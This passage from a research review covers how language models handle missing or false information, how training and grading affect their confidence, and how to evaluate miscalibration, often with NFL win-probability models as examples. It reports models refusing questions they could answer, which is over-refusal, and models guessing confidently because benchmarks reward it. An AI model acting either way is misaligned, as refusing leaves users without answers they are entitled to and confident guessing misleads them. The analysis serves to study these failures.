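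Stated confidence in these untrained models moved in the right direction. As evidence arrived, changes in Kimi K2.6's stated confidence correlated with changes in its success rate at 0.25 to 0.41, depending on the dataset. Training the token-based measure raised the range to 0.47–0.63. Before training, Kimi's stated confidence also had a better Brier score than its token-based confidence on all three datasets. The largest Qwen model showed this advantage on only one, so neither measure is reliably better.

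### Asking for the missing fact

A chat model, unlike a win-probability model, can ask for a fact it lacks. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how often chat models do this. They wrote 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both forms.

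| Response | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the subject was missing, the five models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases, ranging from 31.7% to 35.9% by model. They guessed in the rest, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Almost half of the guesses were right, partly because some shortened questions still strongly suggested one answer.

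Readers would have had trouble telling which answers were guesses. Across both question types, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers to incomplete questions included a hedge slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions named an assumed subject or mentioned that something was missing.

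These figures measure the wording of answers, which is what an ordinary user sees, not the probabilities the models would have stated. The models may also have asked fewer questions because Sadi and colleagues told them to answer "accurately and concisely" and set reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off. Requests for clarification were hard to score. Their raters originally marked many of them as errors, and a later check changed 247 labels to abstentions.

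Tahermazandarani and colleagues studied what they call missing clinical information, but neither of their experiments removed any facts about a patient. They used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In the first experiment, they added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its stated confidence stayed at about 80%. The questions were as answerable as before, so GPT-5 was right to ignore the warnings, although the researchers count the models' steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. A stronger criticism is that the other four models were overconfident with or without a warning.

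In the second experiment, the researchers deleted the correct option and added "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they counted as the right choice.

| Model | Stated confidence, original question | Stated confidence, correct option deleted | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
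| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8% | 97.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 99.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5's confidence fell the most, by about 12 points, while the two smallest models became more confident. Yet GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o, so lowering confidence and declining to answer are evidently separate behaviours.

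The low rates in the fourth column are hard to interpret. The case descriptions still contained enough information to find the right answer, but that answer wasn't on the list. A model that found it might reasonably reject the statement that the information was insufficient, so "none of the above" would have been a fairer option. The confident wrong answers are more informative, because a model that detected that the right answer was missing should not have given another one over 80% confidence.

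### When a model declines too often

A model can avoid every confident error by refusing to answer, so a higher abstention rate is an improvement only if the model still answers when it has enough information. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models on questions about facts they may never have learned, with no passage to consult. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.8% of the questions correctly. Llama declined about 31% and gave false answers to 30%, while Gemma declined less than 3% and gave false answers to 58.7%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* treats as a limit on their usefulness.

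Similar trade-offs appear in retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. When the retrieved text was insufficient, many models in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gave plausible answers that the text did not support. Some also declined questions that the text answered. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking did this 12% of the time, and smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B tended to do it more often.

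In pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of one commercial system's failures were refusals to answer when it had already retrieved the answer. If its designers responded to wrong answers by making the model more cautious, these refusals would become more common.

### False context

False context can do more harm than missing context. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) compared models' answers when given no context, a correct passage, or a misleading passage written by another model. Three small open models (Fanar1-9B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) answered 3,000 questions from two standard collections. Each model answered every question 15 times in each condition.

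Zhou and colleagues measured uncertainty from the raw scores a model calculates for its most likely next tokens. They treated higher scores as more evidence and therefore less uncertainty. When a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones, uncertainty fell, as it should. When a misleading passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, uncertainty stayed low or fell further, most clearly for Gemma3-12B. It should have risen, because the passage contradicted the answers the model gave without it.

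The prompt may explain part of this, because it told the models to answer strictly from the sources provided. A model that repeated a false passage was following instructions, and its low uncertainty may have been about what the passage said rather than what was true. However, many real retrieval systems use similar instructions, and their users want to know what is true. The measure also covers only the most certain tokens in each answer, so it could miss uncertainty in the rest of the answer.

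Sports models have the same weakness. If a play-by-play feed wrongly reports that a trailing team has no timeouts, a model that uses timeouts correctly will become more confident that the leading team can run out the clock. It would have made a better estimate with no report, provided it averaged over the possible numbers of timeouts. A model can therefore have low uncertainty just because its input is clear, even if that input is wrong.

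### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Some evidence suggests that the strongest models are better at reporting that something is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

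This is a large improvement on a simple and relevant test, though the ratio alone doesn't show how often Astra still fails. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to prevent such omissions, so the failure rate in those products may be lower. A broken tool is also easier to detect than a fact that nobody mentioned, because the model's attempt to use the tool fails.

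According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills routine gaps in instructions from context and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. This is better than asking about every gap, since many missing facts would make no difference. OpenAI gives examples of this behavior, but they don't show how often Astra recognizes the gaps that matter.

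The announcement also reports a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better). The benchmark seems to measure false claims about the model's own abilities and tools. Fortune (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the system card gave "barely any details" about the test and omitted even the number of questions. That makes it hard to judge what the improvement means for questions with missing context. Neither this score nor the search test shows whether Astra's stated probabilities fall by the right amount when someone withholds a fact.

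### From answers to events

All these experiments test whether a model answers correctly or indicates that something is missing. None has the model estimate the probability of an event, such as a team winning. Their results are relevant to event forecasts but don't carry over directly, for three reasons.

A high probability may be right even when an important fact is missing. In the earlier football example, 96% is the calibrated forecast for a model that doesn't know whether the opponents are in field-goal range. Lowering it to 60% would make the forecast worse, even though it might look suitably modest.

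More information can also lower a confident forecast. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence to rise as hints accumulate, which fits their guessing games because they kept only conversations that eventually led to the right answer. In the football example, learning that the opponents are in range should lower the leaders' estimated chance of winning from 96% to 40%. Li and colleagues' standard is easier to adapt because it requires confidence to change by the same amount as the success rate, whether up or down.

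Sampled confidence is particularly misleading for events. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning and a researcher asks a model ten times who will win. The best answer each time is the favourite, so a perfect forecaster would have a sampled confidence of 100% and be right 60% of the time. The researcher would have to ask for a probability instead. Repeating that question would show whether the model's forecasts are stable, but they could still be wrong, like its answers about the AFC.

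The AFC error is still the most useful clue to how event forecasts might fail. If a language model assumes that the opponents are out of range without stating it, as it did with the meaning of "AFC", it will give the leaders a 99% chance of winning instead of 96%. That three-point error is much harder to notice than a wrong answer, because the leaders would win most of the games anyway.

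## What in their training makes language models overlook missing information?

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training turns the resulting base model into an assistant, using example answers (instruction tuning), people's preferences between answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have proposed causes of overconfidence at both stages. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the training and then measured the model's confidence or refusals. Most of these experiments use questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and only a few deliberately remove a fact.

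### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing is still the better choice at 1%. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore tend to choose those that guess.

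A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Chance of being right above which guessing pays | Average score for a guess with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 |
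| 9 | 90% | −6.0 |

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification, so a model that notices a missing fact and asks for it will score lower than one that assumes a value and is sometimes right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, so it answered 16.0% correctly but only 20.8% incorrectly. If each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. When told that only correct answers would earn credit,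 GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose to 76.7%.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers conflicted. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 on a measure that deducts one point for each wrong answer. The other three models also lost accuracy and improved on this measure, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

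This is good evidence about which methods a leaderboard favours, but it only suggests that leaderboards made the models overconfident, because the researchers did not train any model under two grading schemes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-7B under right-or-wrong grading and under a scheme that gave half a point for abstaining. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence was 0.37 under the first and 0.31 under the second, which is causal evidence of a small effect. But the prompt used to measure it forbade abstaining, so the result doesn't show whether the model had learned when to abstain.

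The incentive explains why a model answers, but not why it sounds sure. Accuracy scores ignore stated confidence, so a model could guess, add that it is 30% sure, and get the same score. If models guessed only to gain points, they should stop when the penalty for wrong answers is high enough. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four frontier models declined more often, but they still scored worse than if they had declined every question. They apparently overestimated their chances of being right.

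Models can give wrong answers without guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can reproduce common human misconceptions, and that detection methods based on repeated answers can miss consistent errors. The wrong expansion of "AFC" in van Buuren's experiment was also consistent.

The theory also leaves out the kind of omission that matters most here. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Whether that answer is wrong depends on a fact outside the prompt, and they acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover such "latent context".

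### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining encourages good calibration because it minimizes log loss, which is lowest when the model's token probabilities match the real frequencies. If a person's birthday isn't in the training text, a base model should spread its probability over all possible dates. It will probably name the wrong date, but give that date a probability of only about 1/365. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, though it need not be overconfident in those answers.

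Post-training often damages this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, according to charts OpenAI published in 2023. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a larger comparison on 22,267 factual questions, in which calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. The base models made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each, while the post-trained versions often gave invented answers a probability of 95% or more.

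Such comparisons can't show which part of post-training harms calibration. To narrow this down, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with both instruction tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper argues that this is because pretraining and instruction tuning use a loss that rewards honest probabilities, and DPO does not. The comparison is close to causal evidence, but it covers only one family of models.

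People's preferences could also favour overconfidence directly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a model trained to please them picks up this bias.

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning also made models overconfident, whichever dataset the developers had used. The researchers then tried label smoothing, which changes the training target. If the next word in an example is "Denver", ordinary training pushes its probability towards 100%. Label smoothing aims for something lower, such as 90%, and divides the rest among the other tokens. This reduced calibration error in every model they tested, with almost no loss of accuracy, which is causal evidence that the usual target contributes to overconfidence, at least on multiple-choice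 questions.

Instruction tuning can also make models' stated confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways, and instruction-tuned models were worse calibrated than base models each time, regardless of the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. A model that fills a gap with a guess might therefore become more confident in that guess once it appears in the model's own reply.

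The evidence that base models are well calibrated is mainly about their token probabilities, and the confidence they state isn't always accurate. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 39.7% of one set of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.53, which implies an average stated confidence of about 93%. Post-training may affect the two measures differently. A 2023 study that Damani and colleagues cite found that the stated confidence of models trained on human preferences was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

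Outside researchers usually can't make this comparison for the newest models because developers seldom release the base versions. Kalai and colleagues' tests from February 2026 show that overconfidence persisted in four leading models of the time, but they don't show which stage of training caused it.

### Rewards that ignore stated confidence

Models that reason before answering learn partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whether the model adds "60% sure" or "100% sure" to its answer, so it does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

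By contrast, this reward pushes token probabilities towards extremes. Suppose option A is right in 60% of similar cases and option B in the other 40%. If the model chooses A with probability a, its expected reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a, which is highest when the model always chooses A. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that this kind of training will produce overconfidence.

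The same paper describes an open-source project's alternative, which subtracts the probability the model gave its chosen option from the reward. If the model gives A 90%, choosing A earns 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 on average and choosing B earns 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so training shifts probability towards B. At 60% and 40%, both choices earn zero on average and the probabilities stop shifting. On average, this training lowers the Brier score.

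Damani and colleagues applied a similar idea to stated confidence. Their reward is:

c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the honest probability earns the most. The reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance:

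| Stated confidence | Expected right-or-wrong reward | Expected reward with the Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The reward still has to include a point for a correct answer. Without it, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier term, it gave empty or trivial answers and its accuracy fell to zero.

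Log loss carries a similar risk because its penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. In a toy task, a model saw at most five earlier draws and had to predict which of five options would come next. When trained with log loss, it almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the Brier term, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the model trained with log loss didn't do this and performed only slightly worse than the one trained with the Brier term.

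The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on either maths problems or HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs placed among irrelevant ones. These are the calibration errors:

| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Right-or-wrong reward | With the Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
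| Maths | Maths | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy only slightly (62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% for the right-or-wrong reward). The comparison between the two rewards is strong causal evidence that the choice of reward affects stated confidence, including on subjects outside the training set.

The evidence that right-or-wrong rewards make calibration worse is weaker. On HotpotQA, the model trained with them had an error rate and a calibration error of 37%, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Both figures were 46% on the six other datasets. But the base model already stated about 93% confidence on average, so the training mostly failed to correct existing overconfidence. In repeat experiments with OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B, the right-or-wrong reward changed the calibration error on other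 datasets by one percentage point or less.

The repair is also incomplete. The calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. With Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 with the right-or-wrong reward to 0.23 with the Brier term. Prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. Such a prompt lowered the HotpotQA error of Qwen2.5-7B trained with the right-or-wrong reward only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the version trained with the Brier term achieved 0.09 even without the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, and also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

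### Training questions with nothing missing

Questions that are graded automatically need a known right answer, so they tend to include all the information required to find it. For their maths training, Damani and colleagues selected 15,000 problems with numerical answers so that a program could grade them reliably. A model trained only on such problems gets no practice at noticing that a fact is missing.

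Even a perfect calibration reward can't make up for training only on complete questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of complete questions of some kind correctly, and the reward teaches it to state 90% confidence, as intended. People then ask it similar questions, but half of them lack a necessary fact, and it answers only 40% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is now 65%, but it will keep stating 90% unless it can recognize the incomplete questions.

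The most direct evidence is Li and colleagues' finding that training on complete evidence alone gave worse results on every measure than training that included incomplete cases. Damani and colleagues also trained on incomplete cases, using a HotpotQA training set in which a third of the questions came with both key paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither. However, they measured the calibration error of 0.03 on test questions that apparently had both paragraphs, so it shows good calibration on complete questions but doesn't show whether the model's confidence fell when a paragraph was missing.

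Older experiments varied the number of unanswerable questions in training. *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. About 6.5% of its automatically generated training questions had no answer in the recording's description. When the researchers removed these questions, the model's refusal rate on unanswerable test questions fell from 69.3% to 51.9%, while its performance on ordinary questions hardly changed. The comparison shows a causal effect, though the audio itself may have answered some of the supposedly unanswerable questions. Even without this training, the model still refused about half of the unanswerable test questions, so it had probably learned some of the behaviour in earlier training.

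*R-Tuning* (2023) had a larger effect by training models to say "I don't know". After this training, LLaMA-13B refused to answer 95.9% of questions based on false premises, compared with 6.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) uses a similar approach in reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem and 0 for any other answer to it.

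A false premise may be easier to notice than a missing fact in a sensible question. High refusal rates can also come from general caution. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the method that most reliably refused unanswerable questions also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which told it to answer "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It had learned to decline only when told that it could. The paper recommends always including the instruction, which is easy but doesn't help when a user writes a prompt without it.

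### Knowledge that stops at a date

A language model's training text ends at some date, so the model can be missing a variable that changed later, even when the question looks complete. For example, the NFL changed its regular-season overtime rules in 2025. Under the old rules, a touchdown on the first possession won the game, so a model that knows only those rules might give a team that scored one a 100% chance of winning. If opponents now came back to win 12% of such games, the right forecast would be 88%.

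Allowing for a possible rule change would not help much. If the model assigned a 10% chance to the rule having changed, its forecast would be 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 88% = 98.8%. To get much closer to 88%, it would need to find the current rule or receive it in the prompt.

The evidence for this cause is only suggestive. Kalai and colleagues list questions that differ from the training text as a source of errors, but their example is a trick question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead, not an outdated fact. Their account of pretraining does suggest why models might give outdated answers with high confidence. Models make few errors about facts that recur often in their training text, and an old rule may appear in thousands of articles while its replacement appears in few or none. Researchers could test whether this causes the errors by training copies of a model on text ending at different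 dates and comparing their confidence about rules that changed between those dates.

A search tool can supply the new rule, but the model must first recognize that its information may be out of date. Calibration training on older questions does little to encourage this, because the old rule was correct for all of them.

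## Which evaluations would catch these errors?

A model can have a very low calibration error even if it gives the same forecast to teams with very different chances. A developer who suspects that a model lacks an important fact will probably check calibration error first, but there are better tests. Most require the tester to have some idea of which fact is missing.

### What average scores leave out

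Choosing inputs by calibration error alone would have excluded the bookmakers' point spread from nflfastR's model. Adding the spread slightly worsened calibration error, from 0.0055 to 0.0066, but cut log loss from 0.52 to 0.44, which means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 59% to 64%. Baldwin also reports that the model's favourite lost 23% of the time with the spread, compared with 27% without it.

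Measuring calibration error won't catch a model's omission of the point spread, because the resulting errors cancel. Without the spread, the model gives a home team the same chance of winning at kickoff whether bookmakers expect it to win by seven points or lose by seven. Pro Football Reference's formula would give these teams chances of about 70% and 30%. If the two kinds of team are equally common, a forecast of 50% for both is perfectly calibrated.

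Baldwin also grouped the most confident forecasts together. He rounded each forecast to the nearest five percentage points, so 98% and 99.9% ended up in the same bin.

A missing input raises log loss, but only slightly if the input matters on few plays. nflverse reports that new end-of-game rules in nfl4th lowered the model's log loss in the last two minutes by 0.0013. That is more than four times the standard error, so the improvement is probably real. Raising the win probability from 90% to 100% on 1.2% of those plays, all in games the team won, would lower log loss by about the same amount. The same rebuild also restored the away team's timeouts, but nflverse gives no separate figure for that change.

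The field-goal-range example shows how much an average can hide. The "blind" model gives the leaders 96.05% every time, while the "sighted" one gives them 99% when the opponents are out of range and 40% when they are in range. Their expected Brier scores are:

Blind: 0.9605 × 0.0395 = 0.0379

Sighted: 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.0214

The difference, 0.0165, is the grouping loss, the penalty for giving the same forecast to cases with different chances. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a formula that separates it from other errors:

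Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

In this formula, p is the forecast, c is the win rate among all cases that received that forecast, and q is the chance of winning given every available fact. The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. (Perez-Lebel and colleagues sum the errors for both possible outcomes, so their figures would be twice as large.) The table includes a third forecaster, which assumes that the opponents are out of range and always forecasts 99%.

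| Forecaster | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 0 | 0 | 0.0214 | 0.0214 |
| Blind, always 96.05% | 0 | 0.0165 | 0.0214 | 0.0379 |
| Always 99% | 0.0009 | 0.0165 | 0.0214 | 0.0388 |

Developers often repair a model by recalibrating it, replacing each forecast with the win rate observed for that forecast. Recalibrating the forecaster that always predicts 99% would recover only 0.0009 of the 0.0174 it loses because it lacks information about the opponents' position. Perez-Lebel and colleagues likewise found that recalibrating image classifiers left their grouping loss unchanged.

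A Brier score alone can't reveal grouping loss either. As they point out, a score of 0.15 could come from nearly ideal probabilities or from poor ones. The two NFL models that Ruscio and Brady compared both scored about 0.15.

### Splitting the record by the missing fact

The simplest test is to check calibration separately for each value of a suspected missing variable. The analyst takes forecasts in a narrow band, such as 95% to 97%, groups them by the variable's value, and compares each group's average forecast with its win rate. The test needs game results and a record of the variable, whose value must have been available when the model made each forecast.

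In the example, the analyst would look only at games with the opponents in range, and a dozen of these are enough. If the 96.05% forecast were right for them, the leaders would lose about 0.5 of the 12 on average, but they lose about seven. The table gives the chance of a false alarm in a slice where the win rate is no different, and the chance of catching the error in the slice where it is.

| Losses in 12 games that count as an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the error |
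|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1.0% | 99.7% |
| 4 or more | 0.09% | 98.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.006% | 94.3% |

Testing more games would not expose the error unless the evaluation scored the right subset separately, because the leaders win 96.05% of all games in this position, exactly as predicted.

An analyst can test a long list of candidate variables with little risk of a false alarm. Checking 1,000 slices of 12 games each, and flagging only those with at least five losses, would give about a 6% chance of any false alarm and a 94% chance of catching the error. The hard part is including the right variable in the list and having its values recorded.

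An analyst would need about 240 games in this position to collect the dozen, because the opponents are in range in only 5% of them. Detecting smaller errors requires much larger slices. If a model gives teams a 90% chance of winning and they actually win 87% of the time, an analyst needs a slice of about 840 games for an 80% chance of detecting the error.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the language model Mistral-7B in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Its confidence was close to the share of correct answers overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Splitting people by fame, measured by how many Wikipedia pages link to theirs, revealed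 a much smaller difference, so testing that split alone would have missed most of the problem.

### Searching many variables at once

Regression can test several candidate variables at once. The analyst subtracts each forecast from the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and checks whether the variables predict these errors. In the example, the blind model's average error is +0.03 when the opponents are out of range and −0.56 when they are in range, so the coefficient for "in range" is −0.59. If nothing is missing, all the coefficients should be close to zero on new games. The analyst should again count games rather than plays when judging whether a coefficient could be due to chance.

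A regression can miss a variable whose effect changes direction depending on another variable. In Sports Info Solutions' old model, the errors for winning and losing teams partly cancelled, so a regression on "fourth quarter" alone would have shown little effect. The analyst would have had to include the interaction between the fourth quarter and which team was ahead.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that covers such combinations. According to Perez-Lebel and colleagues, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to extend calibration from a few chosen groups to every group that an algorithm can efficiently identify. An audit searches many groups for one where forecasts and results differ by more than a set tolerance. If it finds one, the developer corrects that group's forecasts and searches again.

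The number of groups grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts define 40 groups one at a time and another 760 in pairs. With ten bins of forecasts for each group, the audit makes 8,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 400 of these would look wrong by chance. The auditor therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second set of games to confirm the apparent errors from the first.

An audit can find a missing variable only if its data include facts that the model didn't receive, such as weather reports, injury lists or the position of the ball. Suppose an auditor groups forecasts only by the blind model's own inputs, such as the score, the clock and who has the ball. If the model averages correctly over the opponents' position, its forecasts will match the win rate in every group, and it will pass the audit.

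A variable that predicts the errors may be a stand-in for something else. If a model is overconfident about games played in the cold, the cause might be the wind or the effect of cold on kickers. Adding temperature would improve the forecasts either way, but the improvement might not last if the link between cold and wind changed.

### Changing one fact

A tester can also change only one fact in a description and check whether the forecast moves in the right direction and by about the right amount. This test doesn't require game results, so a tester can try thousands of positions in an afternoon. It does require a rough estimate of how much the fact should matter, which can come from the rules, past frequencies or a trusted model.

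A test needs to check how far a forecast moves as well as in which direction. In nfl4th's old home-team model, whose code is in *apply win prob*, changing the away team's timeouts from three to zero would not have moved the forecast, and the bug would have been obvious. But nfl4th averaged that model with nflfastR's, so the combined forecast would have passed a test of direction alone while moving only about half as far as it should have.

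Developers can also prevent a model's estimate from moving in the wrong direction when a variable changes. Baldwin's code for the nflfastR model that uses the point spread stops a team's win probability from falling when it has more timeouts, or from rising when its opponents have more. The rebuilt nfl4th has similar constraints, including one that prevents a touchdown from lowering a team's chances. However, a model that didn't use timeouts at all would still satisfy the timeout constraints.

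Changing an input very slightly can reveal a badly fitted model. nflverse found that nfl4th's old estimate of the chance of converting a fourth down jumped by several percentage points from one yard line to the next. In the old punt model, moving the punting team by one yard could shift the receiving team's average starting position by up to 2.5 yards, which made close recommendations flip back and forth along the field. Nothing in football explains such jumps, so they indicate poor fitting rather than a missing input.

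Sometimes a forecast moves in the wrong direction even though it is accurate on past data. In the pneumonia study by Caruana and colleagues, adding asthma to a patient's record lowered the predicted risk of death. A doctor would have recognized this as backwards, but the model would have passed a calibration check on the hospital's records.

The test's main weakness is that it covers only facts the tester thinks to change. It also provides little evidence of what a language model does when the prompt omits the fact. The model might correctly give 99% and 40% when told the opponents' position, but still assume they are out of range when it isn't told.

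### Removing context

To test that, researchers withhold information and measure what happens to confidence. In his experiment with shortened passages, van Buuren also calculated how much of the original uncertainty the text resolved:

Share resolved = (H₀ − H) / H₀

Here H₀ is the entropy of the answers without the passage, and H is the entropy with it. If the model gives several different answers without the passage but always gives the same answer with it, the share is 1. Across all 400 questions, the complete passages resolved about 80% of the uncertainty.

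The measure fails on confident errors, which matter most. Without the passage, the model gave the same wrong expansion of "AFC" every time, so H₀ was zero. Van Buuren's formula sets the share resolved to zero whenever H₀ is zero, which makes the passage look useless even though it raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. He therefore also reports the change in accuracy, which requires known answers. A tester should compare this change with the change in confidence.

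Van Buuren shortened each passage from the end, so some questions lost the deciding sentence early and others kept it until the final cut. Deleting one identified fact gives a clearer result, especially if the tester also deletes an irrelevant sentence of the same length from another copy, as *SELD* did. Without that comparison, a change in confidence might just reflect the shorter prompt.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose which chemical or biological experiments to run next, with less information in each of three conditions. The models saw full names and properties, properties with generic labels, or only categories. They often performed similarly in the first two conditions, which suggests that they relied on the properties rather than on memories of particular names.

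GPT-5.4 chose aromatic amino acids too often for a protein named TrpB, although these amino acids did worse on average. Compared with bare categories, the full information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 batches.

For event forecasts, a tester can check whether a model averages over a missing fact without waiting for any results. By the law of total probability, the forecast without the opponents' position must lie between 40% and 99%, at a point that depends on how likely the model thinks each position is:

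Implied chance of "out of range" = (forecast without the position − 0.40) / (0.99 − 0.40)

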